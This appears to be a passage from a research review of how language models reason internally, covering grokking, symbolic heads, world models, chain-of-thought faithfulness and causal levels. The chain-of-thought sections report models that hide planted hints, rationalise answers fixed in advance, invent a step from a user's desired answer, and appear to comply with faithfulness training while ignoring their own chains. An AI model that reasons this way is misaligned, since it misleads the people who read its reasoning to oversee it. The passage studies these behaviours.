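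At the start of grokking, replacing the activation that held the intermediate entity seldom changed the answer, which suggests that the network had stored each two-hop fact whole. As accuracy on new combinations rose, the same replacement changed the answer far more often.

Wang and colleagues explain the change by counting the facts each method has to store. A network that memorises everything needs 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop facts, a total of 313,600. One that combines facts needs at most 80,000, because it stores the single facts in its lower layers and a second copy, for the second step, in its upper layers. Training penalises large weights, so it eventually tends to favour the method that stores less. The difference in storage grows with the number of two-hop facts per single fact. When Wang and colleagues raised that ratio from 7.2 to 18, the network reached 96.7% on new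 combinations before it had finished fitting the training examples. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio had no such effect, so the ratio mattered more than the amount of data.

The rule did not extend to chains made from the reserved facts. Accuracy on those chains was still zero after two million training steps, because the upper layers had no copy of the reserved facts.

Networks trained on a task that seems equally demanding had no such limit. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes, such as age, and trained a network to say which of two entities was older, or that they were the same age. They left 10% of the single facts out of the training comparisons. After grokking, the network could compare entities using the omitted facts too. Comparison requires two lookups, but neither depends on the other, so the network does both in its lower layers and uses its upper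 layers only to compare the results. It therefore needs just one copy of each fact. The rule it learned for comparison covered every fact it knew, while the same design of network had learned a rule for the earlier task that covered only facts it had practised with.

They then made the comparison task harder by withholding some entities' values, so that the network could work them out only from comparisons with other entities. The network scored 99.3%, where guessing would give 33.3%. They examined its internals and found that it had inferred most of the missing values. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models at the time, scored at most 37.3% with the facts in the prompt.

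Delayed improvement is not a reliable sign of a general rule, however. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a grokked model may not use a generalising circuit, and that a model can acquire such a circuit without grokking. In its experiments, a transformer that shares weights between layers followed the same path on familiar kinds of data before and after grokking. Wang and colleagues instead described a switch from memorising to combining, and the shared weights may explain the difference. Either way, researchers can't identify a general rule from the training curve alone and have to examine the circuit itself.

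### Abstract patterns

Facts about entities always involve particular names. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for a rule that applies to any symbol, using patterns of random tokens. A prompt might contain "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by "ks ixe". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks". If the examples had followed the pattern ABB, it would be "ixe". Llama 3.1 70B got 95% right after two examples, and associations between the tokens could not have helped because the tokens were random.

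They found three groups of attention heads that do the work in sequence:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads mark the last token of each example as an A or a B, according to which earlier token it matches.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt. They use the marks from the examples to predict whether the next token should be an A or a B.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that has that role in the unfinished example and raise its score.

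The second stage produces only a role, and the third turns that role into a token. The role is similar to a variable in a computer program, where one instruction can refer to whatever value the variable currently holds.

In the main intervention, the researchers built pairs of prompts whose examples ended in the same token, but that token had the role of A in one prompt and B in the other. Patching the early heads' output from one prompt into the other moved the answer towards the one that fits the first prompt's pattern. If those heads only recorded which token they had seen, the patch should have had no effect. Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers started with low-scoring heads, they had to ablate nearly all the heads to get the same effect.

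The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still contained some information about the particular tokens. But Yang and colleagues trained a decoder to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens, and it was over 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of the activation represents the pattern the same way whatever the tokens are.

The researchers repeated the patching on 12 more models. All three groups of heads appeared in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, which did the task almost perfectly, but the evidence for them was weak in the GPT-2 models, which did it badly. The three stages also appeared in letter-string analogies and in verbal analogies about synonyms and antonyms. The heads used for the random-token patterns overlapped a good deal with those used for letter strings, but much less with those used for verbal analogies. Across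 these tasks, the models seem to reuse the same stages more than the same heads.

Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* tests more strictly whether one component serves different cases. Patching the induction stage from one prompt into another worked even when the prompts shared no tokens. Wessel also copied activations from prompts with more examples into prompts with fewer. Accuracy rose from 17% to 88% when the receiving prompt had one example, and from 1% to 56% when it had none. The later stages could evidently apply a rule even when the prompt had too few examples for the model to reliably infer it.

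Small models make it easier to study why a network learns roles. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns and varied how useful a shortcut would be. At one extreme, any token could be an A or a B. At the other, half of the vocabulary appeared only as A and half only as B, so a network could succeed by learning which tokens belonged to which role. To measure how far a network used abstract roles, they replaced the average activation for one role with the average for the other and recorded the flip rate, which is how often the answer changed to match.

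All the networks scored close to 100% on ordinary test prompts, but the flip rate fell from 98% when no token had a fixed role to almost zero when every token did. The difference also showed in the networks' answers when the roles were reversed at test time. Networks trained with fixed roles and a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed the reversed prompts, but those with a much larger vocabulary passed, even when every token had had a fixed role in training, perhaps because learning thousands of separate associations takes longer than learning the pattern.

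More varied rules had a similar effect. With 100 tokens and no fixed roles, the flip rate was 5% for networks trained on two rules and 95% for those trained on ten. The architecture mattered much less, and even a plain feed-forward network with no attention had a flip rate of 100%. Li and Webb's transformers reproduced the symbol abstraction heads but not the other two groups, so the experiment explains only part of what Yang and colleagues found in large models.

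### Propositional logic

Logical problems require a model to apply operations such as "and", "or" and "not" as well as match symbols. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 8B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 11 rules of propositional logic, using problems with one or two steps. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and requires the model to give the truth value of C immediately. The answer is "true", and changing B to true makes it "false".

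They first replaced the activations for each part of the prompt with an average, one layer at a time. Removing the facts did the most damage in early layers, removing the expression in middle layers, and removing the final question in late layers. To check whether this pattern only reflected the order of the text, they repeated the test with the expression before the facts. The stages stayed in the same order in all four models.

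Patching then showed that in early layers the information was concentrated at the words "true" and "false" in the facts. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, the effect moved from those words to the places where the expression mentions A and B, as though the models were filling in the values. This shift was weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral. On harder rules, the late layers still depended on the original facts, and this dependence correlated with difficulty at about 0.45 across groups of problems.

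Chen and colleagues also identified three types of attention head: splitting heads that attend to the commas between clauses, transmission heads that gather information within a clause, and fact-retrieval heads that attend to the truth values. In Qwen3 14B, ablating the top 64 fact-retrieval heads cut the right answer's lead in probability over the wrong one by 0.74. The drop was 0.72 for transmission heads and 0.39 for splitting heads. Ablating 64 heads outside these groups had almost no effect. In Llama, the three types were hard to tell apart, and in Mistral, ablating unrelated heads also did serious damage.

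The models go through the same sequence of stages across 11 rules, which is evidence against a separate circuit for each rule but does not show that the models apply the rules. Any method of answering needs the facts, the expression and the question, and a model that had learned many separate cases could collect them in the same order. Telling the two apart depends on how the models compute "or" from two truth values. This step probably happens in the feed-forward networks, and Chen and colleagues did not work out what those networks compute.

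The analysis covered only pairs in which the model answered both the original and the altered problem correctly. These made up about 75% of pairs for the Qwen3 models with the facts first, but 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Some of the "successful reasoning" in the two weaker models must therefore be luck. The problems also have at most two steps, so they don't show whether the same stages could handle a longer proof.

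### Board games and planets

A general procedure can also take the form of a world model, an internal record of a situation that a network updates and uses. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The training data were lists of moves, with no description of the board or the rules.

Probes could nevertheless read the contents of each square from the network's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to change the colour of a piece on one square, the network's predictions changed to the moves that were legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. The network cannot have memorised what to do in those positions, so it must have used its representation of the board to predict moves.

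A 2024 analysis cited by Nikankin and colleagues complicated this result by finding that Othello-GPT predicts legal moves with many separate heuristics. For example, one might treat D3 as legal if C3 holds an opponent's piece and B3 one of the player's own. Using such heuristics doesn't rule out a general procedure, because the rules of Othello define a legal move by patterns of this kind along each line from a square, and a complete set of them would be the correct rule. The remaining questions are whether the network's set has gaps and whether it keeps the board up to date correctly in unusual games.

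Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested world models in a different way, by teaching a network something new. If it understands Othello in terms of boards, it should generalise in terms of boards. The researchers assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, train the network briefly on a few labelled games, and record its predictions for others. After many rounds with different labels, they calculate two scores:

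respecting state = share of pairs with the same board that get the same prediction

distinguishing state = share of pairs with different boards that get different predictions

Both measures are needed, because a network that always predicts 1 scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second. In the tests, networks trained on Othello tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the board itself, so they often treated different boards with the same legal moves as alike. This is compatible with the earlier intervention, because a network can use a record of the board to choose moves and still fail to use it when learning a new task.

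In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, recorded as a series of positions. It predicted future positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it briefly to output the gravitational force on a planet at each point. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The network's estimates were poor. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted these estimates, it produced a nonsensical law that changed with the set of solar systems used. They conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics.

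But predicting an orbit does not require knowing the forces involved. Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them, and a network that fits an ellipse to past positions can continue the curve. That would be a general procedure, although not Newton's. The force test therefore shows that the network had not learned a reusable Newtonian model, but it may still have learned another general rule.

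Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of position from its token vectors had an R² of 0.86, and circular orbits came out as blurred clouds. Such imprecise distances make it hard to learn a law that depends on the square of the distance.

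Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses. To get something closer to Newton, they also had to limit how far back it could look. Newton's law needs only the two latest positions. If r₀ is the previous position, r₁ the current one and Δt the time between them, the next position is approximately

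r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ − Δt² × GM × r₁ / |r₁|³

where GM sets the strength of the sun's gravity. Take GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, with a planet that moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). The formula gives (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places for a circular orbit. Fitting a circle through a long series of earlier positions would give the same prediction, so accuracy alone cannot tell the two methods apart.

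Liu and colleagues report that the networks fitted curves when given a long context and developed internal representations of force when given a short one. As in Li and Webb's experiment, the networks learned the more fundamental rule once the alternative became harder to use. The difference is that Liu and colleagues knew which rule they wanted and could design the training to suit it, which nobody can do for a law that is still unknown.

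### Whether heuristics can count as reasoning

A sceptic can point out that in several of these studies, networks that were highly accurate on new test problems used narrow methods. Li and Webb's networks with fixed roles were nearly perfect until the roles changed, and the orbit network was accurate until it had to predict a force. Ordinary text is full of associations that make shortcuts useful, so a large model has probably learned many of them. On this view, the model seems general because it has so many narrow rules that it seldom meets a problem none of them covers.

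The best evidence for a general procedure is that patching works between prompts with no tokens in common, since a rule tied to particular tokens could not transfer that way. In the comparison task, a network also applied a rule to facts it had never used with that rule before. And a method can be made of small parts and still apply broadly, as the last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows.

Defenders also reply that human skill is partly heuristic. Yang and colleagues mention a long line of psychological research on content effects, which shows that people do better or worse on logically identical problems depending on the subject matter. Language models show similar effects. If people count as reasoning despite this, traces of particular tokens in a model's abstract roles should not disqualify the model.

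This reply counters the demand that reasoning be perfectly abstract. It is less reassuring to someone deciding when to trust a model, because a model's gaps may not fall in the same places as a person's. Changing the numbers in a three-digit subtraction would not stop most people from solving it, but it sometimes stops Llama 3 8B. A person unsure of 226 − 68 can also work it out on paper, one column at a time. A model can do the same in a chain of thought, provided that its answer depends on the steps it writes.

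## Testing whether a written chain of thought does the work

When asked for 111 + 435, a model might write that 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546, and then answer 546. But many models can add three-digit numbers without writing anything, so the model could have computed 546 before writing the first line. The text would look the same whether or not the model used it to get the answer. To find out whether the answer depends on the text, researchers edit the text, read and change the model's activations, or do both.

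### Three routes to the answer

The text may carry the computation. In that case the model produces 541 in one line, reads it back in the next, and has no other source for the answer. Alternatively, the model may fix the answer first and then write a justification for it. It is also possible that the text and hidden computation both contribute. These possibilities predict different results:

| Test | Text carries the computation | Answer fixed before the text | Both contribute |
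|---|---|---|---|
| Change a number in the chain | The answer follows the change | The answer stays the same | The answer follows on some problems |
| Probe for the answer before the chain | Near chance | Accurate | Above chance, or accurate on some problems |
| Change the activations before the chain, keeping its words the same | Little effect | The answer changes | The answer changes on some problems |

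The last test keeps the words the same because early activations can also affect the answer by changing what the model writes.

In the mixed case, a researcher has to disrupt either the hidden computation or the written text while leaving the other intact. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) proposes finding a hidden signal that predicts the answer before the decisive text appears, then comparing runs where the signal is intact but the text contains errors with runs where the text is intact but the signal is ablated. If the model does better in the runs with the signal intact, the hidden signal matters more. The ablation also has to do more harm than a sham, a matched change that should be irrelevant. Despite the paper's title, its results depend on the task. For Qwen3-8B, they favoured hidden computation on ordinary problems and the written text on a group the paper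 calls "constitutive".

A chain can also be unfaithful by omission. Suppose a prompt mentions that an expert favours option B, and the model writes a page of argument for B without mentioning the expert. The answer might depend on every line of that argument, and the chain would still leave out the expert's influence. Researchers can test for such omissions by planting hints in the prompt, whereas editing the chain tests whether the answer depends on it.

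### Editing the chain

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much models' answers depended on their written chains of thought by cutting the chains off early, rewording them, inserting mistakes, and replacing the text with meaningless filler. The dependence varied widely between tasks. On most tasks, larger models depended on the chain less than smaller ones did, probably because they could solve more of the problems without it.

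In a truncation test, a researcher cuts the chain at several points, asks for an immediate answer at each, and plots the accuracy. Rising accuracy doesn't by itself show that the content helps, because a longer chain also gives the model more positions to compute in, as the list of numbers from 1 to 300 did for Claude Opus 4. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested partial traces from reasoning models, which companies train to write long chains before answering. They found that the gains came from the traces' content rather than their length or style.

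A model can use the content of a written chain of thought without following its argument. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports that shuffling the sentences in a chain has little effect on accuracy. If one sentence contains "541 + 5 = 546", a model can copy 546 from it wherever the sentence appears.

Copying can also make the results of an error test misleading. An edit to the last line may change the answer only because the model copies that line, and an edit further up may leave the answer unchanged because later lines still contain the right total. Researchers should try edits at every position and remove or regenerate the text that follows each one. They also need to know how often the model answers correctly from the question alone.

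Training a model to write better-looking chains of thought doesn't necessarily make its answers depend on them. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) describes an attempt to enforce faithfulness by penalising unfaithful reasoning. The model's chains appeared to comply, but its answers were often causally independent of their content, even when the chains were long and detailed.

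Some problems allow a check without any edits, because there are very few ways to solve them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) use the Collatz function, which halves an even number and triples an odd one before adding 1. Starting from 22, the sequence runs 22, 11, 34, 17, 52 and so on, and reaches 1 after 15 steps. If a model correctly answers 15 steps but its chain leaves out these values, it must have got the answer some other way. Finding the values in the chain doesn't prove that the model used them, since a model that had memorised the answer could still write out the sequence.

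### Planted hints

Hint tests also go back to 2023. Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" (2025). According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they gave the models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

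*Necessity protects chain of thought monitoring by prevention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares problems that a model can solve only by writing out steps with problems for which the steps are optional. Across three model families, misleading cues almost never changed the answer when the steps were necessary, but changed it up to 41% of the time when they were optional. In the worst case, a model followed the cue on 40% of problems and acknowledged it in one of 489 traces.

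Harder problems are not always safer, though. Anthropic's team found that models disclosed hints less often on graduate-level science questions than on the easier MMLU benchmark. This is compatible with the earlier result because problems can be hard in different ways. A long sum is hard to do in one pass but easy to do in written steps, so a model that writes them out has little use for a hint. If a chemistry question requires a fact the model doesn't know, writing more won't supply it, and the hint may be the best evidence the model has.

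*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that nobody expects a person's explanation of a decision to list everything that influenced it. It also argues that Turpin's experiment refutes only the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer solely through the chain. A model could leave out the hint and still need its chain to do algebra. This is a good reason not to treat omissions as proof that a model doesn't use its chain. It is less reassuring for someone who reads chains to detect bad influences, because the chain may omit those influences.

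### Reading the answer before the first word

If a model chooses its answer before writing its chain of thought, a probe should be able to find that answer in the activations at the end of the prompt. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso found that probes often could do this for instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests. In an earlier version of the study, *Post-hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, Cox trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations before the chain, on tasks such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Cox then used the probe's direction to steer the model while it wrote.

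When steering produced wrong answers, the chains of thought went wrong in two ways. In some, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. For example, the premises might be that an athlete plays basketball and that touchdowns belong to American football, and the conclusion that the athlete plausibly scored a touchdown. Others contained a made-up premise that supported the wrong answer. Both patterns are consistent with the model already having its answer before it writes the chain.

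Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) combined probes with hints in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They tested three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) on four sets of multiple-choice questions covering general knowledge, science, common sense and algebra. They asked each question without a hint, then with a hint for each option in turn. The hint could be an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag marking the option as the "correct choice".

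An answer counted as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, aligned if it chose that option even without the hint, and resistant if it kept a different answer of its own. Hints worked best on the common-sense questions, and resistance was most frequent on algebra. This again suggests that hints have less influence where written steps are useful.

The probes read the residual stream just before the chain began and predicted whether the answer would be motivated. Mirtaheri and Belkin excluded chains that mentioned the hint. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random case of another kind. The probes scored between 65% and 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

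Other probes used activations from the end of the chain to distinguish motivated answers from aligned ones. This is hard to do from the text alone because the final answer matches the hint in both cases. The probes did better than GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the prompt, chain and answer, though only slightly better for Llama. A stronger monitor might have narrowed the gap. Even probes that used only activations from the prompt did about as well as GPT-5-nano.

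Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked when the activations contained the hint. In layer 20 of Qwen, on MMLU questions with an expert's opinion as the hint, a probe identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the chain. Accuracy dropped almost to the chance level of 25% in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But across the models and question sets, probes could also identify the hint at the end of chains whose answers did not follow it, so high probe accuracy doesn't show that the hint determined the answer.

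These probes predict whether a hint will change the answer, rather than reading a finished answer. A probe could succeed by detecting that the model is unsure, since a model is presumably easier to sway on questions it finds hard. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not change the activations the probes rely on, and they leave open whether those activations help cause the motivated answers.

### Sub-answers computed during the chain

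Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, reached a very different conclusion using problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Given three worked examples, a model writes out the equations, works out B = 5, substitutes it and ends with A = 6. The researchers trained a linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position on 10,000 problems, then tested the probes on 2,000 more that shared no sums with the training set.

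Before the chain began, the best probe for A in Qwen2.5 7B was right 17.9% of the time, and the best probe for B 50.5%. Accuracy for both rose to nearly 100% during the chain, usually a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, accuracy for A before the chain was between 18% and 26%. When the researchers added an equation that wasn't needed for the answer, its value never became reliably readable in Qwen2.5 7B.

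The models may have partly worked out B while reading the question, because 50% is well above the 10% expected from picking a digit at random. To test whether the models used this early value, Kudo and colleagues patched in activations from a problem with different numbers, one equation and four layers at a time. In Qwen2.5 7B, patching the chain often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while patching the question had little effect. Patching "B = 2 + 3" in the question hardly changed the value of B that the model wrote in the chain, but patching the same equation in the chain did change it. In some other model families, patching the question did have a weak effect.

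The final answer depended most on the latest equation stating the value it needed, as we would expect if the model wrote down a value and then read it back. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chains are faithful, at least in this setting. They did not study what determines the chain itself, and their examples largely dictated its form.

They attribute the conflict with Cox's result to the difference in tasks. A model can judge a sentence about sport from stored knowledge, so it can have an answer before it writes. Cox's probe also performed poorly on a logical deduction task, which the model had to work through in steps. Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment also fits this explanation, since one of their question sets was MMLU, and Kurtulush found that writing out steps helped little on MMLU.

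Whether a task needs a chain also depends on the model. Kudo and colleagues' problems require one to three additions or subtractions, and GPT-6 Astra can do far more than that in one pass. Astra might therefore work out A before writing anything, yet still produce the same chain as Qwen. So a finding that small models use their chains on a task needs to be retested on larger models.

### Moving activations between runs

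Researchers can also insert activations from a run with a chain of thought into a run without one. If the chain helps because of the computation it triggers, the inserted activations may provide some of the same benefit.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, tried this with sparse autoencoder features in Pythia models of two sizes, 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K. A prompt for the chain condition contained three worked examples with step-by-step solutions, while a direct prompt contained only the problem. The researchers copied the values of selected features from the chain condition into the direct one and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

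Δ log P = log P(answer, patched) − log P(answer, unpatched)

In the larger model, the patch consistently helped. In one setting, copying two features raised the log-probability by more than 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25 if the logarithms are natural. In the smaller model, the effects varied widely and were often harmful. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes a model's internal processing more faithful, but only if the model is large enough.

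The experiment is weak evidence about written chains, though the size difference is interesting. The researchers took activations from layer 2 at the last token of the input, so the features could reflect the worked examples and the kind of answer they call for, rather than any steps towards it. They also trained a separate autoencoder for each condition, so feature 12 in one need not mean the same as feature 12 in the other. In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between conditions. Chen, Plaat and van Stein take this to mean that useful information is widely distributed, but the patch could also just be making the model more likely to write in the format of an answer. The model can also still get the problem wrong after a large rise in log-probability.

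*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that features shared by chain-of-thought and direct-answer runs have similar causal effects in both. This would make sense if writing out steps gives a model more chances to use mechanisms it already has.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) shows that a model's activations can contain more than its written chain of thought. The researchers took activations from runs where the model wrote out a chain on GSM8K problems and inserted them into runs where it answered directly. This sometimes produced correct answers, even when the original chain was wrong. In those cases the text evidently didn't match the hidden computation, though the patch may only have copied a finished answer.

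### Which sentences matter

Most chains contain sentences that restate the question or check an earlier result, so a single score for the whole chain can hide how much each sentence matters. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar, Nanda and Conmy measured the effect of each sentence on the final answer. They had a model continue the chain many times from just after a sentence, and many times from just before it, where the model usually wrote a different sentence instead. If the final answers differed greatly between the two sets, the sentence was important.

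"Thought Anchors" studied a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the answer is 19. The chain of thought was heading for 20 until the model wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal and count from there. Across the problems studied, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to affect the final answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation. This is plausible because the model usually gets the same result when it repeats a routine calculation, but it could easily have made a different plan.

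*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* uses a similar measure on competition mathematics. The potential of a partial chain is the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from there. If 30 of 100 continuations succeed before a sentence and 80 succeed after it, the sentence raised the potential from 0.3 to 0.8. A sentence can also lower the potential, for instance by starting an approach that won't work.

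Resampling takes a lot of compute, since 100 continuations at each sentence of a 50-sentence chain add up to 5,000. AttriCoT, a method Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues introduce in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, needs less. It treats the parts of a chain as variables in a causal model and estimates how much each one raises or lowers the log-probability of later parts. The number of forward passes grows linearly with the number of parts, and the method doesn't need access to activations.

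*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tests whether a later step depends on an earlier one by removing the earlier step and having the model regenerate the later one. The model always picks its most likely next token, so any difference comes from the missing step rather than random sampling. Another language model judges whether the new step means the same as the old one. The dependencies that people infer from reading such texts often differ from the ones the test finds.

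A sentence in a chain of thought can influence the answer without describing what the network computes. For example, "Wait, let me check that" can change an answer even though it contains no mathematics. But removing a necessary calculation may have no effect if the model can redo it in one forward pass.

### Working backwards from a hint

Attribution graphs can show where a number in a chain of thought came from. The Anthropic study that traced the Dallas prompt also examined the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out for three maths problems. When a step required the square root of 0.64, the graph contained features for computing the root of 64, so the text matched the computation. When a step required the cosine of 23,423, the graph showed no sign of a calculation, so Claude had apparently guessed the value it wrote down.

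In the third problem, Claude had to multiply the same cosine by 5 and round down, and the user said they had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. According to the graph, Claude got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. In radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

This example reveals more than a chain that merely omits a hint, because it shows the hint producing a specific false step. It also shows why editing the text can mislead researchers. If they changed 0.8 to 0.6, Claude might well multiply by 5 and answer 3, and the chain would seem faithful even though the original number came from the desired answer. But three graphs can't show how often Claude does any of these things.

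J-space ablation gives broader but less specific evidence. It hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on GSM8K much less when the model wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing puts intermediate values in the text, so the model has less need to hold them in J-space. If so, the model relies partly on the written steps to reach its answer.

A simpler possibility is that each line of a chain requires only a short inference, and the ablation leaves short inferences mostly intact. The two explanations overlap, but a further experiment could test whether the text has taken over from J-space. If it has, an ablated model should follow an error inserted into the chain more often than an intact model does, because it has less hidden computation to correct the error.

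### When the edit changes the process

Researchers who use error tests assume that a model treats an altered chain as it would treat its own. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They studied three-digit addition in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They made 256 chains in the format of the 111 + 435 example, changed one number in a step, and checked the next number the model produced. If "511 + 30 =" becomes "611 + 30 =", a model that relies on the text should write 641, and one that ignores the change should write 541.

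The model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time, averaged over five steps. Even when it only had to copy the total to complete the sentence "So the sum is", it copied the altered total only about half the time. It gave the original total the rest of the time, so it must have had another source for the number.

The researchers then let the model continue freely and labelled 60 of the results by hand. They also had a language model label all 3,072.

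| What the model did after the error | Labelled by hand | Labelled by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added an odd extra step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Gave the right answer without acknowledging the conflict | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In the last two rows, the model looks like it is justifying an answer it already had. Explicit corrections are ambiguous, because a model could detect the error by redoing the sum or by comparing the line with a total it had computed in advance.

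Because the model so often detected the error, Kang and colleagues suspected that detecting it changed how the model computed its answer. They tested this on the step that adds the tens. Instead of changing the text, they patched the altered number into the activations at one layer at a time. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the result that follows from the altered number, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original result. Kang and colleagues suggest that early layers check the chain for inconsistencies, so a patch after that check goes undetected. A very late patch would fail simply because later positions have already read the original number.

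For the second test, they recorded attention weights from runs on 20 other problems whose chains contained no errors. They then forced the model to use those weights while it read a chain with an error. It followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% with its normal attention. To check whether freezing attention was enough to cause the rise, they repeated the test with weights from runs that did contain an error, and the model followed the altered number only 14.7% of the time. The model apparently shifts its attention away from a number that doesn't fit.

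This resembles the self-repair that follows an ablation, but here a single wrong digit is enough to trigger it, so the usual error test underestimates how much a model relies on an intact chain. If a model follows an inserted error, that is still good evidence that it uses the text, but a model that doesn't may have either ignored the chain or read it closely enough to reject the error.

The 73.3% is also an imperfect measure of normal reliance, because forcing attention weights from other problems onto a run is itself an unnatural intervention. It comes from one step of one task, and the pattern was weaker at most other steps. Kudo and colleagues partly avoided the problem by patching a whole equation's activations at once, which probably left less of the old value for the model to compare with the new one. Harder problems should force a model to rely more on what it has written, but as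 Kang and colleagues point out, the individual steps of a hard problem are often easy, so a model may still detect an altered step and work around it.

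## Testing whether a model can reason about causes

The answer to a question about causes, unlike the answer to a sum, can depend on how the numbers came about. The same statistics can support one answer if a doctor sees that a patient took a drug and a different one if the doctor gives the patient the drug. A network that has learned only which things occur together will therefore get many such questions wrong, and researchers can calculate in advance which wrong answers it should give.

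### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) explains roughly as follows:

1. Association concerns seeing. How does seeing x change my belief in y? The quantity is P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x holds.
2. Intervention concerns doing. Would y happen if I did x? The quantity is P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets x regardless of what normally causes it.
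3. A counterfactual concerns a case that has already turned out one way. What would have happened in that case if x had been different?

Suppose a drug has no effect. Let Z be 1 if a patient is young, X be 1 if the patient takes the drug and Y be 1 if the patient recovers. Half of the patients are young. Young patients take the drug with probability 0.8 and old ones with probability 0.2. Recovery depends only on age, with probability 0.9 for the young and 0.1 for the old. Among patients who took the drug,

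P(Z=1 | X=1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If doctors gave the drug to everyone, half of the people taking it would be young, so

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

Age (Z) is a confounder, meaning that it affects both whether patients take the drug and whether they recover. Adjusting for Z means weighting the two age groups by their share of all patients instead of their share of those who chose the drug.

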